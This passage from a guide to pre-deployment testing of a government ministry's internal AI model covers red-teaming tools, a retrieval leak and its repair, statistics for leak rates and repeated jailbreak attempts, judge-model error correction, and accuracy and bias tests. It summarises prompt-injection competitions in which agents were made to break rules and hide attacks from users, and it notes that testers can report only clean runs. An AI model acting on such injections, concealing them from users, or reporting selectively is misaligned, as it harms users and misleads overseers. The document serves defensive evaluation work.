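After a person has found the leak, the team can use a program to find out how far it extends. If the team collects 60 useful conversations and runs each one ten times from each of the 12 accounts, it will have 7,200 conversations to check. At ten seconds each, they would take 20 hours to run one after another, or a night with several running at once.

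Several free tools can help. Garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia, sends large sets of known attacks to a model and applies automatic detectors to the replies. PyRIT, from Microsoft, is more of a toolkit for building attacks. It can encode or translate a prompt, use a second model to write the next message based on the last reply, and use another model to score the result. Moonshot, which IMDA released as an open beta in May 2024, combines red teaming with benchmarks, according to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024).

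None of these tools comes with the ministry's access lists, so none can detect a leaked case note. The ministry has to add its own detector for the canary references, run the tool from every account and connect it to the search log. Someone should also read a sample of the answers to look for paraphrased leaks.

Ren and colleagues asked 15 red-teamers about automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for them but didn't rely on the existing ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Newer models may have made the tools more accurate. One interviewee had already found a good way to divide the work. He collected false stories himself and had ChatGPT rewrite each one in many versions. Testers could create variants of the lighthouse attack in the same way, by having a model write 200 other pairs of questions that begin with a rule and end with "my unit".

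Singapore's government has gone furthest in turning such tests into a shared service. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how its technology agency, GovTech, tested two public-facing chatbots before their release. The team wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. The prompts covered undesirable content, specialised advice (such as medical or legal) and political content, which could make the civil service look partisan. Teams could skip tests that didn't fit their chatbot, such as medical tests for one that teaches biology.

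A judge model decided whether each chatbot had refused. Goh and colleagues treat refusal as a cautious proxy for safety, because even a kind, accurate reply may be one a government chatbot shouldn't give. They work for GovTech and say the tests exposed risks early enough for the developers to fix them, but their case study gives no scores, so readers can't see how much the chatbots improved.

Litmus grew out of this pilot. According to GovTech Singapore's May 2025 product page, *Litmus*, the service can run its tests automatically whenever developers change an application. The page still labelled it a proof of concept. Its companion, Sentinel, provides filters to address the problems Litmus finds.

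The ministry could borrow this arrangement for forbidden content, where the same prompts suit many agencies. It would need a different one for retrieval, because the pilot treated each chatbot as a closed box with one connection, and its three categories didn't include one employee reading another's file. A ministry that passed this test would know little about whether its manager could reach the lighthouse case.

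### Triage, repair and retest

By the end of the second week, the testers have 35 successful attacks. Many are rewordings of the same attack, and the specialist with full access traces all 35 to three faults. The team ranks the faults by how much harm they could do and how easily an employee could trigger them. The lighthouse leak ranks first because an honest manager found it by accident.

Its record looks like this:

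| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access level | A manager's account and the chat window |
| Steps | Ask about the rules on long absences, then ask in the same conversation how they worked in her unit |
| Number of tries | Ten new conversations; the answer exposed the canary in seven |
| Content exposed | The cause of an absence, from a personnel case; the case was in the search results all ten times |
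| Cause | Separate code handles follow-up questions; it searches under an old technical account and skips both access checks |
| Repair | Every search now carries the user's groups, and the database rejects any search without them |
| Retest result | No canary in the answers or search results in 50 conversations with the original steps and 200 with variants; the personnel officer still retrieved the case in ten out of ten |

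"Number of tries" must include a definition of a try, which here is a whole conversation. "Content exposed" should describe the kind of information without copying it, because many people will read the report. The cause is the hardest field to fill in from outside and the most important for fixing the problem.

The developers' first repair was a line in the system prompt telling the model not to discuss individual absences. The canary then appeared in only one answer out of ten, but the search still retrieved the case every time. Testers who checked only the answers might have accepted this repair. The testers who found the fault repeat the attack with both the old wording and new wording, because developers can easily end up fixing only the exact example in the report. They also ask ordinary questions about sick leave to check that the repair hasn't made the assistant refuse them.

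Some faults will remain after testing. When the UK's Government Digital Service prepared to launch a pilot of GOV.UK Chat in November 2024, its internal tests had already produced jailbreaks. It strengthened the filters, took advice from the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and other government specialists, and planned to monitor the pilot closely. It acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that users could still jailbreak the chatbot, though people asking everyday questions were very unlikely to see harmful content.

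That was a reasonable risk for an experimental tool that helped people find business and trade information, because someone who forced it to write something offensive would mostly embarrass the government. The same reasoning doesn't work for personnel cases, where a single success exposes a colleague and the person asking may mean no harm. The post also omits the number of attempts and successes, so another department couldn't use it to judge its own chatbot. The ministry's partners would learn more from the table above, with technical details removed if necessary.

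The director of personnel decides which remaining faults to accept and records her reasons. The testers add their successful attacks to the set that the ministry reruns after every change. An administrator then deletes the exercise's canaries from the live index, caches and backups, except the few the ministry uses for its daily checks. Otherwise, a new personnel officer may mistake a canary for a real record and try to arrange a fictional employee's return to work.

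## What test results do and do not prove

After the developers repaired the lighthouse leak, the testers held 250 conversations and never saw the canary. An assistant that still leaks occasionally could produce the same result by luck. Before accepting the risk, the director of personnel needs to know how high the leak rate could be without the tests detecting it.

Suppose the testers next make 300 independent attempts, each a new conversation with a different question, and find no leaks. If every attempt has the same probability p of a leak, the chance of 300 clean attempts is (1 − p)^300. With a leak rate of 0.1%, a clean run would happen 74% of the time, so it is weak evidence against that rate. With a rate of 2%, it would happen only about once in 430 runs. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5% and reject any rate that would produce a clean run less often than that. The highest rate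 left is the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

At 20,000 questions a day, a 1% leak rate means about 200 leaks a day. The true number may be zero, but 300 test attempts without a leak can't rule out a number as high as 200. A single leak among the 300 would raise the upper bound on the leak rate to about 1.6%.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound | Leaks a day at that rate |
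|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 2 |

Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives nearly the same bounds, so a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many attempts. To show that the assistant leaks less than once a year, or once in about five million questions, the ministry would need about 15 million clean attempts. Run one after another at ten seconds each, they would take almost five years. This is an old problem in software engineering, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on it.

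*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that clean results are still informative where failures would be common. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, is about 14 times as likely with a failure rate of 0.5% as with one of 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely with a rate of 0.05% as with one of 0.1%, because both rates would usually produce a clean run. The ministry can therefore learn a good deal about rude replies from a few hundred attempts, but very little about a leak that happens once in 10,000 answers.

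The bound also assumes that the ministry reports every run. An assistant with a 1% leak rate has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing a 300-attempt test without a leak. A project team that ran the test 14 times would therefore have about an even chance of getting at least one clean run, and could show the director only that run.

Testers need to look at results as they arrive and decide when to stop. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound on the chance that the next conversation will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid however often testers check the results. It is useful because the ministry can repair the kinds of failure it has already seen. The method builds on one for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a new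 species. If 1,000 pilot conversations reveal five kinds of failure, and three of them appear only once, the chance that the next conversation reveals another kind is roughly 3 in 1,000. Li and colleagues' bound would be higher than this estimate because it allows for an unlucky sample.

### Separate rates for questions and attacks

A bound applies only to the kind of input the testers sampled. If 270 of the 300 attempts were ordinary questions and 30 were attacks, the bound for attacks alone would be 9.5%, even though the bound for all 300 attempts is about 1%.

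For ordinary questions, the ministry can randomly sample its pilot log. If staff keep asking similar questions after launch, multiplying the bound by 20,000 gives a sensible daily figure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same multiplication to three definitions of failure. A ministry that counts only harmful answers will get a lower total than one that also counts every answer that should have been a refusal.

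The ministry has no log of attacks, so it doesn't know how many people attack, how often or how well. The number of leaks depends on all three, so the ministry can't estimate it from the success rate alone. If attacks succeed 5% of the time, multiplying that rate by 20,000 questions wouldn't give the number of leaks, because most questions aren't attacks.

Results from attacks are little guide to how an assistant handles ordinary use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. An assistant could refuse every prompt in those sets and still show a manager the wrong file when she asks about sick leave. Kaur adds that the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the public sets resemble real attacks.

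### What happens when someone keeps trying

An employee who gets a refusal can ask again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten tries and 63% in 100. At two minutes a try, an employee could make 100 tries in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

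The formula can be badly wrong when tries aren't independent. For example, testers might try 100 wordings of an attack once each on two assistants and measure a failure rate of about 1% for both. On the first assistant, every wording works 1% of the time, while on the second, one wording always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks a wording at random and repeats it 100 times has a 63% chance of breaking the first assistant and a 1% chance of breaking the second. If he instead tries each wording once, he is certain to break the second.

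Real prompts fall somewhere in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines experiments in which researchers repeated many prompts and averaged the results. The average success rate rose more slowly with extra tries than it would if every prompt had the same p, as happens when some prompts almost never work. A ministry that puts an average rate into the formula may therefore overestimate how often blind repetition succeeds.

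It may also underestimate a person who learns from each refusal, because p then rises with each try. A single refusal doesn't prove that a question is safe. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models which had refused a request could answer it when someone sent the same words again.

### Thirty prompts repeated ten times

The testers could also reach 300 attempts by writing 30 prompts and running each one ten times. This is much less work, but the repeat runs add little information, because an assistant that handles a prompt well once will probably do so again.

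Survey researchers measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ (rho) is the intra-class correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of the total variation in results that lies between groups, here the prompts. It is 0 if repeated runs of one prompt vary as much as runs of different prompts, and 1 if a prompt always gives the same result. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

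*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, ran each prompt 20 times and found a ρ of 0.258. The design effect was therefore 5.90, and the 2,400 responses were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. If the ministry's ρ were 0.25, its design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25, and its 300 runs would be equivalent to about 92 independent ones. The upper bound would rise from 1% to 3.2%, or about 640 leaks a day. If ρ were 1, the runs would be equivalent to 30 independent ones and the bound would be 9.5%.

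Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for the bound gives only a rough guide, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. A clean run also can't be used to estimate ρ, because 300 identical results have no variation to measure. The ministry would have to take ρ from an earlier version of the assistant that did fail, or assume a high value to be safe.

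Published results often omit the data needed to make the correction. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 test prompts produced a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't state how many were harmful. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

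Attacks that are worded differently can also belong to the same hidden group. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained two copies of the model, each to resist one tool's attacks, then tried new attacks on both copies using 40 difficult tasks. At worst, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed 19 tasks and the other failed 11. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

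The researchers suspect that the tools kept reusing a few tricks. RL-Hammer could pass its own check for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The ministry's own 35 successful attacks came from three faults. If a supplier claims to have tested its product against thousands of successful attacks, the ministry should ask how many techniques they represent.

Running 300 different prompts once each gives a better estimate of a leak rate than running 30 prompts ten times each. Repetition is still the right way to measure how reliably one known attack works, as when the lighthouse question exposed the canary in seven out of ten conversations.

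### Correcting for the judge model's mistakes

A program can find a canary's reference string by exact match, but deciding whether an answer recommends a dismissal takes judgement. If a judge model makes that decision, it will miss some forbidden answers and flag some acceptable ones. Its sensitivity is the share of forbidden answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it passes.

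Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 50 of 1,000 answers, or 5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction first developed for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.68 ≈ 4.4%

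About 44 of the 1,000 answers were forbidden. The judge caught 31 of them, missed 13 and wrongly flagged 19 acceptable answers. It therefore flagged 50 answers in total, and this uncorrected rate of 5% is close to the true rate only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If the assistant had given no forbidden answers, the same judge would still have flagged about 2%, which the ministry could mistake for 400 failures a day.

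A clean result also needs correcting. This judge should raise about six false alarms in 300 acceptable answers, so if it raises none, someone should check that it is working. Even if people read every flagged answer and find only false alarms, the judge may have missed some forbidden answers. It catches only 70% of them, so the upper bound on their rate rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because the ministry has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled answers. If people labelled 50 forbidden and 200 acceptable answers, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 7.9% around the 4.4%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so labelling more acceptable answers would narrow the interval most. The labels also contain errors, since people sometimes disagree about an answer.

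Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the mix of good and bad answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that these rates can differ sharply between the models being judged. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which measures how useful the judge is and equals zero for a judge that guesses at random. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. When Fiedler used one model's error rates for both models on these questions, the correction gave a confident result in favour of the worse model. The ministry should therefore label a new set of answers whenever it changes its model.

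Asking the same judge to rate an answer several times helps very little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reported in 2025 that ten ratings per answer were worth only as much as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

The method used to judge whether an attack succeeded can affect the results more than any correction. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when a program only checked for refusal phrases, 50% when a judge model assessed the answers, and 42% in the researchers' informal reading. Checking only for refusals can overstate success because an incoherent answer may contain no refusal and still give an attacker nothing useful.

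### A low rate and a broken model

The same results from a public competition can look very different depending on what one counts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 2025 competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants, who shared $171,800 in prizes, tried to make AI agents break rules in 44 simulated jobs, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records.

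*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later round in which 464 participants could use only indirect injection. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent hide the attack from its user.

| | 2025 competition | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
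| Range between models | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Models broken at least once | All 22 | All 13 |

The most resistant model in 2025 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1,613 successful attacks against it in 110,089 attempts, or 1.47%. Participants made this model, like all the others, fail at least once on every target behaviour, even though a buyer might find that rate acceptable. The most resistant model in the later round, Claude Opus 4.5, did better, but attackers still broke it on 13 of 37 behaviours.

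An attacker needs to find only one method that works and can then reuse it. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 strong attacks from the 2025 competition and ran them against 19 models. A single attack per behaviour produced violations on 20–60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks brought most models close to 100%. In the later round, attacks that had broken the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when Dziemian and colleagues reran them. The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 includes all the failed attempts made while searching for an attack that worked. If one official at the ministry found a working message and sent it to a colleague, the colleague would be far more likely to succeed.

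The attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas, since successes in the later round rose roughly in step with attempts until the end. But conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger writing to the ministry would have neither advantage. The success rates also average results from beginners and experts, so they don't apply to a particular office.

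The same caution applies when comparing published figures. Zou and colleagues also report an average success rate of 12.7%, which must rest on a different denominator or weighting, because 62,000 is only 3.4% of 1.8 million. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched in December, publishes results for new models. According to iAfrica, its prompt-injection scores measure whether a model fails within 15 attacks. Converting such a score into a rate per attack requires assuming that the attacks are independent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks.

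### Attacks that nobody has tried yet

More testing tightens the bound on failures for the kinds of inputs that testers sample, but it can't provide a bound for an attacker, who can choose other inputs. Suppose one unusual sentence always makes the assistant recommend a dismissal, and no tester ever types it. The ministry could run three million ordinary questions without a failure, and anyone who discovered the sentence would still succeed every time. Kaur shows mathematically that, without an assumption linking the test inputs to the real ones, a clean test sets no upper limit on failures in use.

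Methods for predicting rare failures also depend on assumptions about how test questions relate to real ones. Li and colleagues can adjust for a difference between the two only if they know what it is. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how failures grow as a model answers more questions, assuming that the kind of question stays the same. That assumption is reasonable for 2,000 staff asking about leave, but not for someone looking for a weakness.

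Changing only the attacker can greatly change a test result. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections by practising against other models. It then built a copy of the later competition and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1, as Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios. Human testers had succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they illustrate why a model that withstood earlier testers may still be vulnerable to newer tools.

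Counting the messages in a red-team exercise doesn't solve this problem. In Kaur's analysis, a tester who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial of a search method. To judge how much a search that finds no faults proves, the ministry can try the method on a system with a known fault. For example, it could put the lighthouse fault back into a spare copy of the assistant and see how often testers who haven't heard of the fault find it.

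In an invented example from Kaur, a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so a search that finds nothing cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the method succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, the same result cuts the odds by only a third. Attack success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how good a test is. The calculation covers only the search methods the ministry has tried, and a new one could still succeed.

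### A rule that covers every question

The access rule in the ministry's search can provide stronger evidence, because it works the same way however a question is worded. If every search goes through the rule, no question, tested or not, can retrieve a forbidden passage. The model never receives the text, so the ministry doesn't need to estimate how the model will behave.

The ministry has to verify that every search goes through the rule. A programmer can list all the routes by which software reaches the vector store and read the code for each one. Testing then checks that the code works as written. The combinations of access list and test account are few enough to try every one, as the review did with its 1,440 searches.

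Those searches also show how such a check can fail. If they were a random sample, 1,440 clean searches would give an upper bound of about 0.2% on the failure rate. But they missed the lighthouse leak, and more single questions wouldn't have exposed it, because it came through the separate code for follow-up questions. Someone who traced every route to the database could have found it in an afternoon.

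Since the repair, a user who reaches a route the developers forgot should get an error message instead of a colleague's file. The protection would still fail if a route supplied the wrong user groups or used an administrator's account, so these are the cases for the reviewer to look for.

The rule also relies on correct permissions. Sampling is a good way to check them because documents, unlike attackers, don't change in response to the test, and a random sample represents the whole collection. The clerk's second sample of 300 guidance documents contained no misfiled case notes. This again gives an upper bound of about 1%, so up to about 100 of the 10,000 documents could still be in the wrong place.

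Access rules can't stop the model from guessing at a diagnosis or recommending a dismissal. The ministry has only measured how often those failures occur, and the rates hold for the questions and attackers it tested. Where a fixed rule can prevent a failure, the ministry should use one. Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents and call for designs that restrict what an agent can do and stop outside text from controlling it.

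For evidence about retrieval, the director's record should list the routes to the database, who checked each one, and when. For evidence about forbidden content, it should list the number of different prompts, the runs per prompt, the judge's error rates, the attackers' skill and access, and the upper bound for ordinary questions.

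## How to measure accuracy and bias in an internal assistant

An assistant that never shows anyone a file they aren't allowed to see can still give the manager the wrong rule on sick leave, or describe a woman's illness more mildly than a man's. The ministry should test for both faults before launch. A single accuracy score isn't enough, because it doesn't show which part of the assistant needs repair.

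### Scoring one answer

The manager asked what she has to do when a member of her team has been ill for more than four weeks. According to the ministry's guidance, she must get a medical certificate, hold a meeting by the sixth week, agree a plan for the colleague's return, refer the colleague to occupational health within ten working days, and tell payroll. These five claims come from four passages, because the absence policy covers both the certificate and the meeting.

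The search returns five passages: one each from the absence policy, the return-to-work guide, and an old occupational health guide that nobody deleted, and two about annual leave. The assistant tells her to get the certificate, hold the meeting, make the referral within five working days, and tell payroll.

IMDA recommends splitting a long answer into separate claims and checking each one. Its measures give this answer five different scores.

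| Measure | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall | Needed passages returned / all needed passages | 2/4 = 50% |
| Retrieval precision | Needed passages returned / all passages returned | 2/5 = 40% |
| Grounding | Claims that the returned passages support / all claims in the answer | 3/4 = 75% |
| Answer precision | Correct claims / all claims in the answer | 3/4 = 75% |
| Completeness | Correct claims / all claims in the agreed answer | 3/5 = 60% |

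Grounding and answer precision are both 75%, but a different claim lowers each score. The five-day deadline is grounded in the old guide but is wrong. The advice to tell payroll is correct but ungrounded, because none of the returned passages mentions payroll. Only two of the four claims are both correct and grounded.

Each fault needs a different repair. The ministry should delete the old guide and find out why the search missed the current one and the payroll notice. The search did find the return-to-work guide, so leaving out the plan was a model error.

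IMDA suggests putting recall before precision when tuning the search, because models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant passages. It suggests precision may matter more than completeness in the answer, since users can ask a follow-up question. That reason is less convincing for the ministry, because a manager who has never heard of return-to-work plans won't ask about them.

The quickest way to build an answer key is to have a language model write a question and answer from each passage. The search should then return that passage for that question. This works badly where documents overlap, because the search may find the same rule in another document and the scoring script will count that as a miss. If a judge model grades the assistant's claims, the ministry also has to allow for the judge model's mistakes.

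Summaries often have no agreed answer, so testers compare them with the source document. They can check grounding claim by claim, but to check completeness, somebody has to decide which facts were important enough to include. A summary that copied the whole document would score perfectly on both, so IMDA suggests measuring length as well.

The Singapore Academy of Law and IMDA tested GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises court judgments, by comparing its wording with reference summaries, checking whether the judgment supported each sentence, and then having people read the results. The finished tool highlights weakly supported paragraphs and any name that doesn't appear in the judgment. The ministry could easily copy the name check, since ordinary software can compare the names in a case summary with those in the file.

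### Questions the documents don't answer

The assistant should decline a question if the documents hold no answer. Two more ratios measure this:

correct refusals = unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions

wrongful refusals = answerable questions declined / all answerable questions

The manager's question was answerable and the assistant answered it, so it counts only in the second ratio, as a question the assistant rightly didn't decline.

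Writing unanswerable questions by hand is difficult because the tester has to know everything in the collection. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) describes KnowOrNot, free software that creates such questions automatically. Foo and Khoo work for GovTech. The software splits documents into single facts, has a language model write a question and answer for each fact, and discards questions that are too similar. For each remaining pair, it removes the question and answer from the collection and puts the question to the model being tested. Nothing left in the collection contains the answer, so the model should decline.

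Foo and colleagues tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o on 331 questions about Singapore's rules on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. They varied the system prompt and the material they gave the model. The last column below is calculated from their published rates.

| System prompt | Material supplied | Declined | Gave a mostly wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 1.8% | 75% |
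| Basic | Five most similar entries | 40.2% | 42% |
| Conservative | All remaining entries | 49.2% | 38% |
| Conservative | Five most similar entries | 60.7% | 26% |

The conservative prompt told the model to rely only on the material supplied and to decline if the answer wasn't there. It helped, but the model still gave a mostly wrong answer to about one question in four. Under this prompt, the model declined less often with the whole collection than with only five entries, even though neither contained the answer.

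Newer models may decline more readily, so the ministry should run the test on its own assistant. The ministry must also remove every copy of a fact from the search index, or the assistant may answer correctly from another document.

Evaluators can't rely on a second model to catch the remaining errors. When Foo and colleagues had Google's Gemini check answers against web searches, it accepted 59% of the mostly wrong ones as factual. Its warnings were right 98.7% of the time, so they are worth acting on, but an answer that gets no warning could easily still be wrong.

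The ministry could use the same method to test answers for people with different access rights, treating each file a manager can't open as if the software had removed it.

### Different correct answers for different users

Suppose the benchmark includes the earlier question about the rules on long absences and the ministry's last three cases. A personnel officer should get the rules and a summary of the cases, but the manager should get only the rules. If the ministry scored both answers against the officer's answer key, the correct answer to the manager would look incomplete, and an answer that leaked the cases to the manager would get full marks.

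The ministry can avoid this by linking each claim in the key to the passages that support it. Before scoring an answer, a script removes from the key any claims that the test account isn't allowed to see. A claim stays if the account can read at least one passage that is enough to support it. If a claim depends on several passages together, the account must be able to read them all.

For example, the full key might contain five claims from general guidance and three from personnel cases. An answer with only the five guidance claims is 63% complete for the officer and 100% complete for the manager. If the manager's answer contains all eight, the script should record the three personnel claims as leaks.

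The correct answers for two users can even contradict each other. Published guidance might let staff carry over ten days of leave, while confidential advice records a decision to end this in March. If a manager asks about next year, the assistant should give the published rule and its date. If an adviser with access to the confidential advice asks, it should also give the decision. The manager's answer will soon be out of date, but the assistant has correctly reported everything she is allowed to know.

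Testing 500 questions from 12 accounts gives 6,000 combinations, but most won't need a separate answer key. If 450 questions can be answered from general guidance alone, they need one key each. If each of the other 50 needs three, the total is 600. The script has to rebuild these keys whenever permissions change, or the benchmark will mark correct answers as wrong.

### What bias means in office work

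IMDA defines bias in decision-making as outcomes that are systematically unfair to certain groups. Ministry staff mostly ask the assistant for text, so the ministry needs a definition of bias for each kind of task.

| Task | What would count as bias | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising cases | The assistant states the same facts more fully or directly for one group | Facts kept, softened or left out |
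| Drafting letters | People in the same situation get different promises or a different tone | Commitments, warnings and wording |
| Ranking applications | Equally suitable applicants get different places | Shortlists and positions |
| Advising managers | The same conduct leads to harsher advice about one group | Recommendations and the reasons given |

Testers need to compare many letters to detect drafting bias, because it can be hard to see in a single one. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of earlier research, describes a study of recommendation letters written by GPT-3.5, an old model. The model used more words for assertiveness and achievement in letters about men, and more communal language in letters about women.

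Advice can be biased even if the recommendation stays the same. The assistant might approve flexible hours for both a mother and a father but assume that only the mother will do the childcare. A test that recorded only "approve" or "refuse" would miss this.

### Parity tests

A parity test compares outcomes across groups. Suppose the assistant shortlists applicants for a management course, and the ministry tests it on 200 applications from women and 200 from men. A panel has already judged half of each group suitable.

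| Result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and shortlisted | 66 | 84 |
| Suitable but not shortlisted | 34 | 16 |
| Unsuitable but shortlisted | 10 | 10 |
| Unsuitable and not shortlisted | 90 | 90 |

The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants that the assistant shortlists. It is 66% for women and 84% for men, so the assistant is less likely to shortlist a suitable woman than a suitable man. The false positive rate, the share of unsuitable applicants that the assistant shortlists, is 10% for both groups.

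The assistant looks less biased on a measure that counts all applicants, suitable or not. It shortlists 38% of the women and 47% of the men, a ratio of 0.81. Under the four-fifths rule, which US employment regulators use as a warning sign, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate bias. The assistant passes narrowly because the equal numbers of unsuitable applicants dilute the difference among suitable ones.

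IMDA cites a theorem showing that no system can meet every fairness goal at once, so the ministry should choose its measure before it sees the results. If a person will review the shortlist and the ministry mainly wants to avoid missing good applicants, the true positive rate is a sensible choice.

The size of the gap is uncertain too. With 100 suitable applicants in each group, the 95% interval around the 18-point difference runs from about 6 to 30 points. With only 20, the same difference could easily be due to chance. And if the panel's own judgments were unfair to women, the assistant would score better by copying them.

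### Perturbation tests

In a perturbation test, testers change one detail that shouldn't matter and compare the outputs. This doesn't require a panel to decide which applicants are suitable. They change the names, titles and pronouns in all 400 applications, submit them again, and count how many recommendations change.

In this example, the assistant passes the perturbation test because it ignores gender, but it shows a gap in the parity test because it penalises career breaks. It shortlists 90% of suitable applicants without a break and 30% of those with one. Forty of the 100 suitable women have had a break, compared with ten of the 100 suitable men, so the assistant shortlists 66% of the suitable women and 84% of the suitable men.

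Testers have to change indirect clues to gender as well as obvious ones to find this cause. If they remove the career break from those 50 applications, the number shortlisted rises from 15 to 45. The ministry then has to decide whether a career break is a fair reason to reject someone for this course.

The tests can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the assistant favours men for technical posts and women for administrative ones. Each group has 50 suitable applicants of each kind:

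| Suitable applicants shortlisted | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Technical posts (50 in each group) | 35 | 42 |
| Administrative posts (50 in each group) | 49 | 42 |
| Total | 84 | 84 |

The overall true positive rates are equal, so the parity test does not detect the bias. But swapping the applicants' gender would change at least 28 of the 200 recommendations. Running a separate parity test for each kind of post would also reveal the bias, but evaluators would have to think of doing so.

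Some recommendations change even if nobody edits the application, so the testers should also submit the unaltered applications twice. If 5% of the recommendations change between identical runs and 6% change after the gender swap, the test provides little evidence of gender bias.

### Gender in social-care summaries

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran a perturbation test with real records that a London council collected between 2010 and 2020. In these records, social workers described older people's needs.

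Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words and removed any that would mean something different after a change of gender, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. Llama 3 rewrote each remaining description for the other gender. Software then checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and that each pair of corresponding sentences had the same number of words, not counting gendered words. This left 617 matching pairs.

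Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. The two newer models were Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024. The test rests on counterfactual fairness, under which a system should be equally likely to give any output if only a protected characteristic changes:

P(output | record, woman) = P(output | same record, man)

Summaries rarely match word for word, so Rickman compared their tone and counted terms related to health and appearance.

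| Terms in the summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. The gap was much larger for some individual words. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

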